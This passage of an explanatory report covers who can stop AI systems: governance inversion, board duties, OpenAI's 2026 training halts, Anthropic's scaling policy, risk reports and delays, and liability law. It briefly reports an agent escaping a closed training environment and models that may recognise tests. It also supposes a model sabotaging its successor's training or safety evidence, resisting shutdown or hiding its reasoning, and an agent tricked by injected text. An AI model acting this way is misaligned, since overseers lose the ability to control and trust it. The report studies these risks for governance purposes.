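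The last proposal is for developers to publish how long they took to build each new generation of model and how long an independent team took to complete a review whose scope was fixed beforehand. A long review does not mean that a model is unsafe. The worry is "review debt", which builds up when a developer moves on before anyone has settled important questions about the previous model. The retailer could face the same problem if engineers changed the agent's instructions every day and one team needed three days to check each change. After 15 working days, the team would have checked five changes and ten would be waiting. Each developer would therefore also publish in advance which checks it must finish before taking the next step.

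Rosenbacke and colleagues report no trial of these measures. They list 50 older practices, from football referees to bank stress tests, as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions. The simplest step is still easy to try, because any organisation can publish who holds stop authority without waiting for anyone else.

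### Can more governance mean less control?

Adding records, registers and supervisors could make matters worse if Frimpong's governance inversion hypothesis is right. It holds that as AI becomes more complex and regulation grows, an organisation can gain committees, policies and job titles while losing its ability to decide what its AI systems do. Frimpong describes four mechanisms by which this can happen.

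Authority fragments when a company divides oversight among so many departments that none can act alone. Governance becomes symbolic when a company creates bodies that look responsible but cannot change anything, such as an ethics committee that can advise against a launch but not veto it. Control moves to vendors as a company relies more on their models and compliance tools. Finally, long procedures, overlapping duties and fear of liability paralyse authority when they make people hesitate.

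Frimpong claims that adding a powerless committee itself reduces control, so the retailer would stop a faulty agent more slowly than it did before the committee existed. Sociologists have long known that organisations adopt formal structures for appearance's sake, but their older view implies only that such a committee is useless.

The chance of stopping a system in time depends partly on whether everyone responsible must agree or any one of them can act alone. Suppose four departments each have a 90% chance of answering an urgent call within an hour, independently of the others. If all four must agree to suspend refunds, the chance of reaching everyone needed within the hour is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. If any one of them may order the stop, the chance is 1 − 0.1⁴, or 99.99%. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that rocket launches follow the second rule, since a single "no-go" from any station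 holds the rocket.

Frimpong tests nothing empirically and presents the hypothesis as a guide for future research. The paper does list signs to look for, such as unclear veto power and slow escalation. Researchers could turn the four mechanisms into tests like these:

| Mechanism | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmented authority | After new rules, more people must agree before a system stops | After new rules, one person gains a clear veto |
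| Symbolic governance | New committees almost never change a decision | New committees block or alter launches |
| Control moving outside | Regulated firms depend more on vendors and see less of their systems | Regulated firms win audit rights and better information from vendors |
| Paralysis | The time from alert to stop gets longer | The time from alert to stop gets shorter |

To test whether regulation slows decisions to stop a system, a study could follow the same firms before and after a new rule and compare them with similar firms that the rule does not cover. Finding many committees and slow decisions at banks would be weaker evidence, because complicated systems may explain both. Researchers could use the EU's high-risk duties, due in December 2027, for such a study. Before and after the duties take effect, they could time practice stops of credit-scoring systems, which the duties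 cover, and of comparable systems that the duties do not cover.

A study would have to measure each firm's internal authority before the rule takes effect. Frimpong expects inversion to be strongest where that authority is already weak, but inversion is also supposed to weaken it. Without a starting measurement, the study might not be able to tell whether weak authority came before inversion or resulted from it.

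### When a legal duty creates authority

Rules can also give people power they would otherwise lack. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite US regulations that provide for stop-work authority on offshore installations and protect nuclear workers who raise safety concerns. Under the offshore rules, a junior worker on an oil rig can stop a dangerous job without first persuading a manager.

The law can give such power to outsiders too. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six arrangements for governing AI and rated the US Food and Drug Administration "strong" on accountability for medical devices that use AI. The agency can issue recalls, require label changes and withdraw permission to sell a device. Rost also found that good institutional design seemed to matter more for the ability to correct or halt a system than for some other qualities, such as legitimacy. These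 are one analyst's ratings of six cases, so they are suggestive at best.

Frimpong does not oppose regulation and wants regulators to check whether organisations have concentrated authority and the right to suspend outside systems, so the two positions are compatible. Regulation adds control when it requires organisations to give a named person the power to halt a system, but it may only add work when it requires them to write another policy.

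*OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from the office of Representative Lieu, reports that US lawmakers were stepping up efforts in August 2026 to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Requiring a working switch would improve technical control, but the law would improve institutional control only if it also specified who may use the switch and when.

### What boards decide, delegate and need to know

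A company's board is too slow to operate the switch itself. If the retailer's board meets every two months, it will on average hear about a fault a month late, after the agent has made thousands of further decisions. It should set the limits, give others the power to enforce them, and insist on hearing when they fail. The retailer could divide the work like this:

| Matter | The board decides | Executives and staff decide | Staff must tell the board about |
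|---|---|---|---|
| Losses | The most the retailer may lose in a year and in one incident | Caps and rate limits within those amounts | Losses and near misses above an agreed size |
| New uses | Which uses need its approval, such as paying cash | All other uses | Any change to a use it approved |
| Stopping | Who may stop the agent and who may restart it | Each individual stop | Every stop, how long it took, and every warning that someone overrode |
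| Vendors | How far the retailer may depend on one supplier | Which model and version to use | Loss of access and serious faults the vendor has not fixed |

Directors also have legal duties, but a board could meet them without ever asking who can switch off an AI agent outside working hours.

In IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (2026), 80% of executives said an AI incident had reached their board or senior leadership in the past year. The survey covered 3,221 executives in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees (Nordqvist, *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, 2026). Their answers need the same caution as those in IBM's earlier survey.

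Only 40% of the organisations with such an incident changed their AI policy or framework in response. This isn't necessarily a failure, because a company can repair a faulty agent without a new policy, and writing one after every incident could produce the layers that Frimpong warns about. It would be more useful to know how many boards asked who could have stopped the system sooner.

Nearly all the executives (98%) said their organisation had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level. Yet only 17% named the chief information or technology officer as responsible for harm by AI agents, and that was the most common answer. This spread of answers may be a sign of symbolic governance, but it could also arise if each company had clearly assigned responsibility and they had chosen different people.

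IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) found that 76% of surveyed organisations had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. Appointing one does not ensure that someone can stop a system, because the officer may lack the authority to halt it over the objections of the executive whose department uses it.

When organisations want to deploy AI before their governance is ready, 56% go ahead within agreed limits and 33% delay. But only 37% have a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance, so some boards may be relying on limits without knowing how much money is at stake. 29% of executives expected to need the ability to halt all agent activity immediately as agents become more autonomous in 2027. The other 71% may include executives whose companies already have it.

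### How OpenAI halted its own training

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in is an unusually well-documented case of a company halting its own AI work. OpenAI staff had seen signs of trouble since late May. They began stopping the tests on 19 July, after a security alert that day.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a wider halt that followed. The company immediately paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that this run restarted on 28 August, 40 days after the alert.

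OpenAI had another reason to pause besides the break-in. On the night of 6 August, it concluded that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company's safety framework had already committed it to pausing development at the critical level. Having a threshold in advance probably made the decision to pause easier than working out what the agents' message board meant, which took about eight weeks.

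OpenAI's account meets most of the test that Rosenbacke and colleagues set. The company has given dates and a measurable rule, and it has used its power to stop. But in its posts about the halt and the restart, it has not named the person who ordered either. OpenAI says it is clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve a restart. Under its new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity, the most serious alerts go to its safety, security and research teams. The company does not say in the post whether one team can order a pause alone or all three must agree.

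The halt also held while a competitor carried on. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the halt days after Anthropic had insisted that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI kept working on its products and on smaller training runs, so the halt was only partial, which made it easier to sustain.

Stopping a single agent can still take longer than the 30-minute rule suggests. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, describes an agent that reached the internet from a closed training environment. The 30 minutes start only when responders receive an alert, so the rule does not limit how long an agent can run before anyone notices.

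On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. Within hours it paused training of its latest models, according to an Associated Press report quoted in Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026). This second halt still came weeks or months after the incidents.

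## What do AI developers promise when they cannot guarantee control?

OpenAI halted its training in the summer of 2026 partly because of a promise in its safety framework. A safety framework is a developer's public plan for spotting dangerous abilities in its models and responding to them.

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first framework of its kind, in September 2023. The policy is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, such as threats to human survival. By March 2026, 11 other companies had adopted similar frameworks, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have also drawn on these frameworks.

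### If-then commitments

The 2023 policy rested on if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The retailer could similarly promise to have a daily cap on cash refunds in place before its agent starts paying them.

Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. It defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it did not yet know what models several generations away would require. It promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put the next set of safeguards in place in time.

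A company that cannot guarantee how its models will behave can still promise not to continue without certain safeguards, because it can decide that for itself.

Williams and Freund explain that the 2023 version of the policy made an exception to the promise, letting Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection.

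Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to build stronger safeguards. In May 2025, it activated ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons.

### Why Anthropic changed the policy

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. One reason was that the policy's if-then promises depended on whether a model had crossed a threshold, and Anthropic often could not tell. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous. More powerful models also become available before such trials finish.

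Anthropic had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act. Some governments now require developers to publish safety frameworks, but Anthropic says policy has shifted towards competitiveness and growth, with little progress on safety at the US federal level.

Its remaining reason was that a company may be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND says the level of security needed to protect a model's weights from the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible", and expects that reaching it would take help from national security agencies.

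Anthropic describes the overall difficulty as a collective action problem, because the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. If five developers each create an independent 2% chance of catastrophe, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one developer stops, the chance falls to about 7.8%. It could fall by less, or even rise, if that developer's staff and customers move to a rival with weaker safeguards. But all five developers could reason this way and continue, which would leave the chance at about 9.6%.

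Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. It has revised the policy four times since then. When Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December, the latest version listed was 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026.

### Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings

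Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) presents the plans and recommendations side by side in a table, with a row for each kind of dangerous ability. One row covers misaligned AI, which pursues goals its developers did not intend.

The row applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and some ability to act independently and deceive. It covers systems that could plausibly carry out irreversible sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects the danger to arise first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with its successor's training or with the evidence staff use to judge its safety.

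For the whole industry, Anthropic recommends that a developer make "a strong argument" that its systems will not do this. At first, the argument might simply be that the models are not capable enough. As they improve, the developer would probably need to combine several kinds of evidence:

- restrictions on what models can reach, and reviews of the code they write
- tests showing that models cannot carry out sabotage unnoticed
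- monitoring of how staff use models and how the models behave
- evidence that models do not tend to deceive or manipulate people.

Under its own, shorter plan, Anthropic will publish what it knows about its models' abilities and tendencies, how it monitors the models, and the overall level of risk. It expects to keep meeting the industry recommendation, but says it "cannot make guarantees about an evolving technology" that may become better at detecting and manipulating tests.

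In this row, Anthropic's only firm promise is to publish information. Similarly, a retailer might recommend that every shop cap its refunds, say it expects to cap its own, and promise only to publish what its agent has paid out.

A company can reasonably refuse to guarantee safety, because its tests cannot establish that its systems are safe. But it can still promise particular measures. Anthropic, for instance, could commit to having a person review any code that an AI writes for training the next model.

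### Risk Reports and the Roadmap

Anthropic publishes the promised information in Risk Reports, which it must produce every three to six months. Each covers its public models and any internal models that pose significantly greater risks. The company must describe the threats, its evidence and safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk. The retailer's board needed a similar statement of remaining risk before approving the refund agent.

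The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of Anthropic's directors, must also approve the report if that decision depends heavily on the "marginal risk" argument that a model adds little danger beyond what competitors' models already pose.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) supports its conclusion about misalignment with eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence for such claims. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which might reveal a gap in the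 reasoning but is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It also disclosed that its bioweapon filters had not run on the 133 million contractor chats for about 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic had the filters and had promised to use them, so the unpredictability of language models did not cause this failure. A promise to maintain a safeguard is worth much more if someone regularly checks that it is on.

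Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals for improving safety. The company calls them public goals, not "hard commitments", and says it will openly grade its progress. It also says it will try not to weaken a goal just because the goal cannot be met.

One of Anthropic's goals concerned jailbreaks, which are ways of getting round a model's safeguards. By 1 January 2027, it wanted an internal method for finding them that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that it met this goal on 6 October 2026, after comparing an automated system with the outsiders' results. This is a concrete achievement, but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and judged the result, which Williams and Freund call "grading its own homework".

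### Outside reviewers and a disputed threshold

Anthropic must commission an outside review of a report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research, and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers cannot properly judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review. It had not done so for the August report, according to *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary published soon afterwards.

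Staff can also notice problems. Until July, Anthropic's policy was to give the full report to all employees with ordinary security clearance. It now promises the full report to at least 200 employees and a version with a few passages removed to the others.

METR has reviewed parts of two Anthropic risk reports anyway. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February report, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, was more favourable. It agreed that the risk from the models in use in July was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

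One way to cross the threshold is for AI to help double the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two would have before. In August, Anthropic said the acceleration was less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which had access to the private version of Anthropic's report, calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97. Both statements can be correct, but a reader of the public report could not have known how close the factor was to two. Most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by mid-July.

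On 9 November, Anthropic said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. The next day, in a filing for its stock market flotation, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed in current models. Zinner points out that the two statements do not contradict each other, because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the direction of the company's research.

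Forecasts make sense because test results reveal an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had noticed a previous significant acceleration only after it had happened. But outsiders cannot easily check a forecast, and Anthropic kept some of its forecasts out of METR's published assessment. It is also unclear whether the new finding makes an outside review compulsory, because the rule requiring a review applies to models that have crossed the threshold, and Anthropic has not named such a model.

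Once Anthropic reaches the threshold, it plans to record all its critical AI development work and have AI search the records for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. Here too, it says it cannot by itself guarantee the safety of such advanced AI.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic also makes three promises that apply only in certain competitive situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
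|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and to delay as needed while it keeps a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can show that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and to delay as needed until it does |
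| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

None of these promises requires a delay when several companies are close together and some have weak safeguards. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for. Version 3.1 makes clear that Anthropic remains free to pause, and the company says it would strongly consider doing so. It would make that judgement at the time, when commercial pressure would probably be strongest.

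The promises also require evidence that a company may not have. Anthropic would have to know what its competitors are training and how well their unpublished safeguards work. It admits that it will often lack this information.

### Did Anthropic weaken a binding promise?

Anthropic once described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped that language. Williams and Freund worry that this makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model whose risks are unacceptable. Breaking the old promise would have brought public scrutiny, and keeping it by pausing would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting high risk would get the same reaction.

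They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and note that some people have lost trust in Anthropic. They think Anthropic could still have promised more on its own, such as a minimum budget for its safety goals or board approval for models above a certain level of ability.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, acknowledges that the biggest change is the move away from an implied promise to pause. He regrets that the original policy so strongly implied a binding promise, and argues that a responsible company should not commit to slowing down when others will not. When the evidence of danger is ambiguous, a company that stopped alone might persuade nobody and seem to be raising a false alarm.

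Karnofsky also argues that the old promise put harmful pressure on the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it might have to pause, perhaps for years, to develop safeguards it did not know how to build. Staff therefore felt pressure to conclude that the model had not crossed it, though Karnofsky does not think they reached unreasonable conclusions.

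Anthropic's declaration in November fits this argument. The company said it had met the threshold for automated research when meeting it no longer required the company to stop. Under the old rules, a factor of 1.97 might have been very convenient for Anthropic. This is only one case, though, and it might have made the same declaration even then.

Williams and Freund initially disliked the change but became more positive after studying it. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and the old exception already allowed it to avoid pausing. They note that the company kept its existing safeguards and now explains its decisions about internal models in more detail. They think it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain a promise that nobody will follow.

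That is a good reason to drop a promise the company would have broken, but not to prefer weak promises in general. Anthropic's board can still change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, so the new commitments could be dropped too if they become hard to keep.

### What other developers promise

OpenAI has committed to pause if a model reaches a critical level of hacking ability, which is closer to the original if-then approach. But the April 2025 version of its framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

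The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework relied on safety cases, which are detailed arguments that a developer has reduced a model's risks to a manageable level. Once a model reached a critical level of ability, the company would review its safety case before releasing the model to the public. The company would presumably delay the release if the case was inadequate, though it would judge adequacy itself.

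In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for the models it develops itself. The draft bars them from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). It is 37 pages long and would guide development from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

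Nobody can guarantee that a model will follow rules about shutdown and reasoning, so a developer also needs to decide what it will do when it cannot show that its model follows them. It could promise to pause. For example, if a model appeared to resist shutdown in a test, the developer would keep it off the market until an outside evaluator had repeated the test.

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, has called on the leading laboratories to coordinate, which he says would mean telling third parties how capable their models are (Herrera 2026, *Microsoft AI chief*). This disclosure would give Anthropic some of the evidence it needs for the promises that depend on its competitors.

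### Slowing down

A developer that cannot show that its next model will be safe can also give itself more time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several steps to do so in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026.

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. More than 100 technical employees moved from building more capable models to alignment and related projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

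The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help make later ones more capable. In *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, Gangwar (2026) asks whether any other company will follow.

In a passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. A single rise is weak evidence, but it suggests that investors do not always punish caution.

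The delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, compares it with two waiting periods:

| Measure | Estimated median postponement |
|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities: 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | Full automation of AI research: about 2 weeks; nearly all white-collar work: about 4 weeks |
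| 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model from January 2027 | Full automation of AI research: about 2 months; nearly all white-collar work: 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect in the forecast because research continues during it, so pretraining that starts in January can use whatever researchers have learned since November. A waiting period applies to each new model and also delays the use of AI to speed up AI research. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. The other estimates are also very uncertain, and they depend on companies keeping up the waits for years.

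The value of a delay also depends on how the time is used. If 100 people spend six weeks improving security and alignment, they do more than 11 person-years of work. The delay could be worthwhile if that work fixes a serious weakness before training starts. But if Anthropic learns nothing in those six weeks that would change how it trains the model, it will face the same risk in January.

### Evaluators inside the company

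In an earlier essay in autumn 2026, Amodei proposed that AI companies admit embedded evaluators, independent outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. These evaluators would assess whether a company's safeguards are adequate and work as the company describes. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors, and Amodei reports that it has begun working with such evaluators.

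Evaluators with continuous access could find things they would miss on a short visit, such as METR's to OpenAI. An evaluator working at OpenAI in May might have heard about the agents' message board at the time and asked what it was for. Embedded evaluators could also have checked whether Anthropic's bioweapon filters were running on contractors' chats.

Evaluators also need freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's review of the August report, though METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether this affected the findings. An evaluator who sees everything still cannot stop a training run without the power to do so, which the independent supervisor proposed by Rosenbacke and colleagues would have.

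Amodei wants the law to require every frontier AI company to have embedded evaluators, risk assessments and outside testing. Under his proposals, governments could also block a release, or training and use inside a company, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Lifland supports these proposals but warns that such decisions will involve disputed judgements because the science of risk assessment is still weak.

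### Whether to build what nobody can fully control

In the November essay, Amodei calls pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because AI could bring great benefits, for example in medicine. Amodei also believes that developers can make AI's risks very small, though never zero, and says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that safe AI was impossible. Amodei therefore argues for slowing down enough to take care, with legal limits on how quickly companies can use each model to improve the next.

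Anthropic's role in this plan is to lead what Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". If the company shows that careful practices attract staff and customers, others will copy them. Amodei admits that the strategy works best for a company at the front of the field, and that such a company also speeds the field up.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers this a bad trade. Mowshowitz agrees that careful work makes today's systems safer, but thinks even Anthropic's standards are far too low for superintelligence (AI much more capable than people). If that is right, Anthropic speeds up a dangerous race in return for safety practices that will not be enough.

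Lifland argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible. A pause would gain time and show China that the United States was serious about negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to keep racing, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

Much of the disagreement is about how long it will take to learn to build superintelligence safely. Amodei puts the US lead over China at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. If the remaining safety work took only that long, American companies could slow down and finish it without giving up the lead. Lifland expects the work to take many years. If it does, a slowdown in one country could not last long enough, and an agreement with China would probably be essential. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China on safety, but would continue to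 restrict its access to advanced chips.

They also disagree about what a company should do while it remains uncertain. Lifland wants nobody to build AI that could threaten human survival until developers know with high confidence how to do it safely. Amodei would continue, more slowly, unless Anthropic came to believe that safe development was impossible. When the evidence is as ambiguous as the results of Anthropic's biology tests, Lifland's rule would stop development, while Amodei's would allow it to continue.

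## Who answers for harm the organisation could not prevent?

People usually blame someone only for what that person could control. If a driver's brakes fail the day after a careful mechanic serviced them, few would blame the driver for the crash. An organisation seems to be in a similar position when its AI agent does something nobody could have predicted. But someone still has to bear the victim's loss.

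### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this problem in a 2004 paper, *The Responsibility Gap*. People are traditionally responsible for a machine because they can know what it will do and can choose to use it differently. Matthias argued that this does not hold for machines that learn, because their makers and operators cannot, even in principle, predict everything they will do, so nobody has enough control to deserve the blame. Society could give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

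The main reply is to look at earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but people blame the driver for deciding to drive. Similarly, the retailer does not choose each refund, but it chose the safeguards and chose to use an agent that makes mistakes. It also chooses how to treat the people its agent harms. This reply covers most of the failures companies have reported. For example, Knight Capital could not have predicted which orders its eighth server would send, but it could have set up software to stop trading at a limit.

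The reply is weaker when the harm was unforeseeable. Suppose the refund agent puts a reference code in every email. A customer's own AI assistant misreads the code as an instruction and cancels a repeat prescription, and the customer ends up in hospital. Nobody had ever seen an assistant do this, and no reasonable test would have revealed it. The retailer knew that something might go wrong, but every business knows that. If that were enough for blame, every business would be to blame for any harm it helped cause, however unforeseeable.

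Matthias therefore seems right that the retailer does not deserve blame for this harm. It may still owe the customer an explanation and some help, because it chose the agent and profits from it, while the customer had no say. The maker of the customer's assistant may owe more. The retailer also has to change the code, because a second case would be foreseeable.

On this view, the gap covers only blame for the first instance of a new kind of harm. It could be wider in practice. Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholar Andrew Selbst, who suggests that many AI errors, perhaps most, are unforeseeable unless people can understand how the AI reached its decision.

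Liability depends heavily on how precisely someone had to foresee the harm. In a 1963 British case, *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a boy knocked a paraffin lamp into an open manhole and was burned in the explosion. The House of Lords held that burns were a foreseeable result of leaving the lamps unattended, even though nobody would have expected an explosion. By the same reasoning, a retailer could be liable if its AI agent revealed a customer's address, even if it did so in an entirely new way.

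### How the law treats limited control

Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution and P × L is the expected loss without it. Suppose the refund agent has a 1% chance each year of causing customers £500,000 of harm, so that P × L is £5,000. If a check costing £2,000 would prevent the harm, the retailer is negligent if it leaves the check out. If the check costs £8,000, leaving it out is not negligent, and the customers bear any loss. Courts seldom calculate this exactly, and with AI the probability is often a guess.

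Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer hired and trained them carefully. An AI agent differs from an employee because software is not a legal person and cannot commit a legal wrong. Reed and colleagues add that responsibility for human agents and machines also has limits, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took.

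For contracts, a United Nations model law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions, unless the other party knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, a customer who accepted a mistaken £40 refund in good faith could probably keep it, but a fraudster who tricked the agent into paying £4,000 could not. The model law has no force until a country adopts it.

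Strict liability makes a defendant pay even if it took reasonable care. The retailer would have to pay the £500,000, but it still would not buy the £8,000 check, because the check would save it only £5,000 a year on average. The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 that the main difference from negligence is that strict liability makes a company count the remaining harm when it decides how much of a risky activity to do. If the agent saved the retailer only £3,000 a year, using it would be unprofitable under strict liability but still profitable under negligence, because customers would bear the harm.

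| Rule | Does limited control help the defendant? | What the rule rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Yes, if the harm was unforeseeable or reasonable care would not have prevented it | Precautions that the company can prove it took |
| Vicarious liability | No, once the employee has committed a wrong at work | Careful hiring and supervision |
| Strict liability | Usually not, though the law may allow some defences | Precautions, less use of risky systems, and research into unknown dangers |

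A negligence rule can also discourage a company from looking for dangers, since it must deal with any it finds. Courts limit this problem by asking what the company should have known, but that is hard to judge when the whole industry knows little. Strict liability, by contrast, leaves victims with nothing if the company cannot pay. It could also discourage companies from offering a useful agent whose benefits go mostly to customers.

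### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot concerns a dispute with Air Canada over a few hundred dollars. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the airline's website to look for flights between Vancouver and Toronto. According to the site's chatbot, a passenger could travel first and apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the chatbot's answer linked to a page stating that passengers could not claim the fare after travelling.

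Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied for the refund within the 90 days, but did not get it. An airline representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

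Moffatt won a claim of negligent misrepresentation, which means giving someone misleading information without taking reasonable care. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest was interest and fees.

The decision does not settle what would happen if a company had taken great care. Air Canada provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the tribunal could not assess how well the airline had tested it. Rivers reasoned instead that customers should not have to check one part of a website against another. The airline also relied on its contract terms but did not produce them. A company with good test records and clear terms might have had a stronger defence.

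Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the ruling as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley's *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* (2024) calls the ruling a low-level decision with rather superficial analysis. Other courts do not have to follow it, but a company would be unwise to expect them to be more sympathetic to the same argument.

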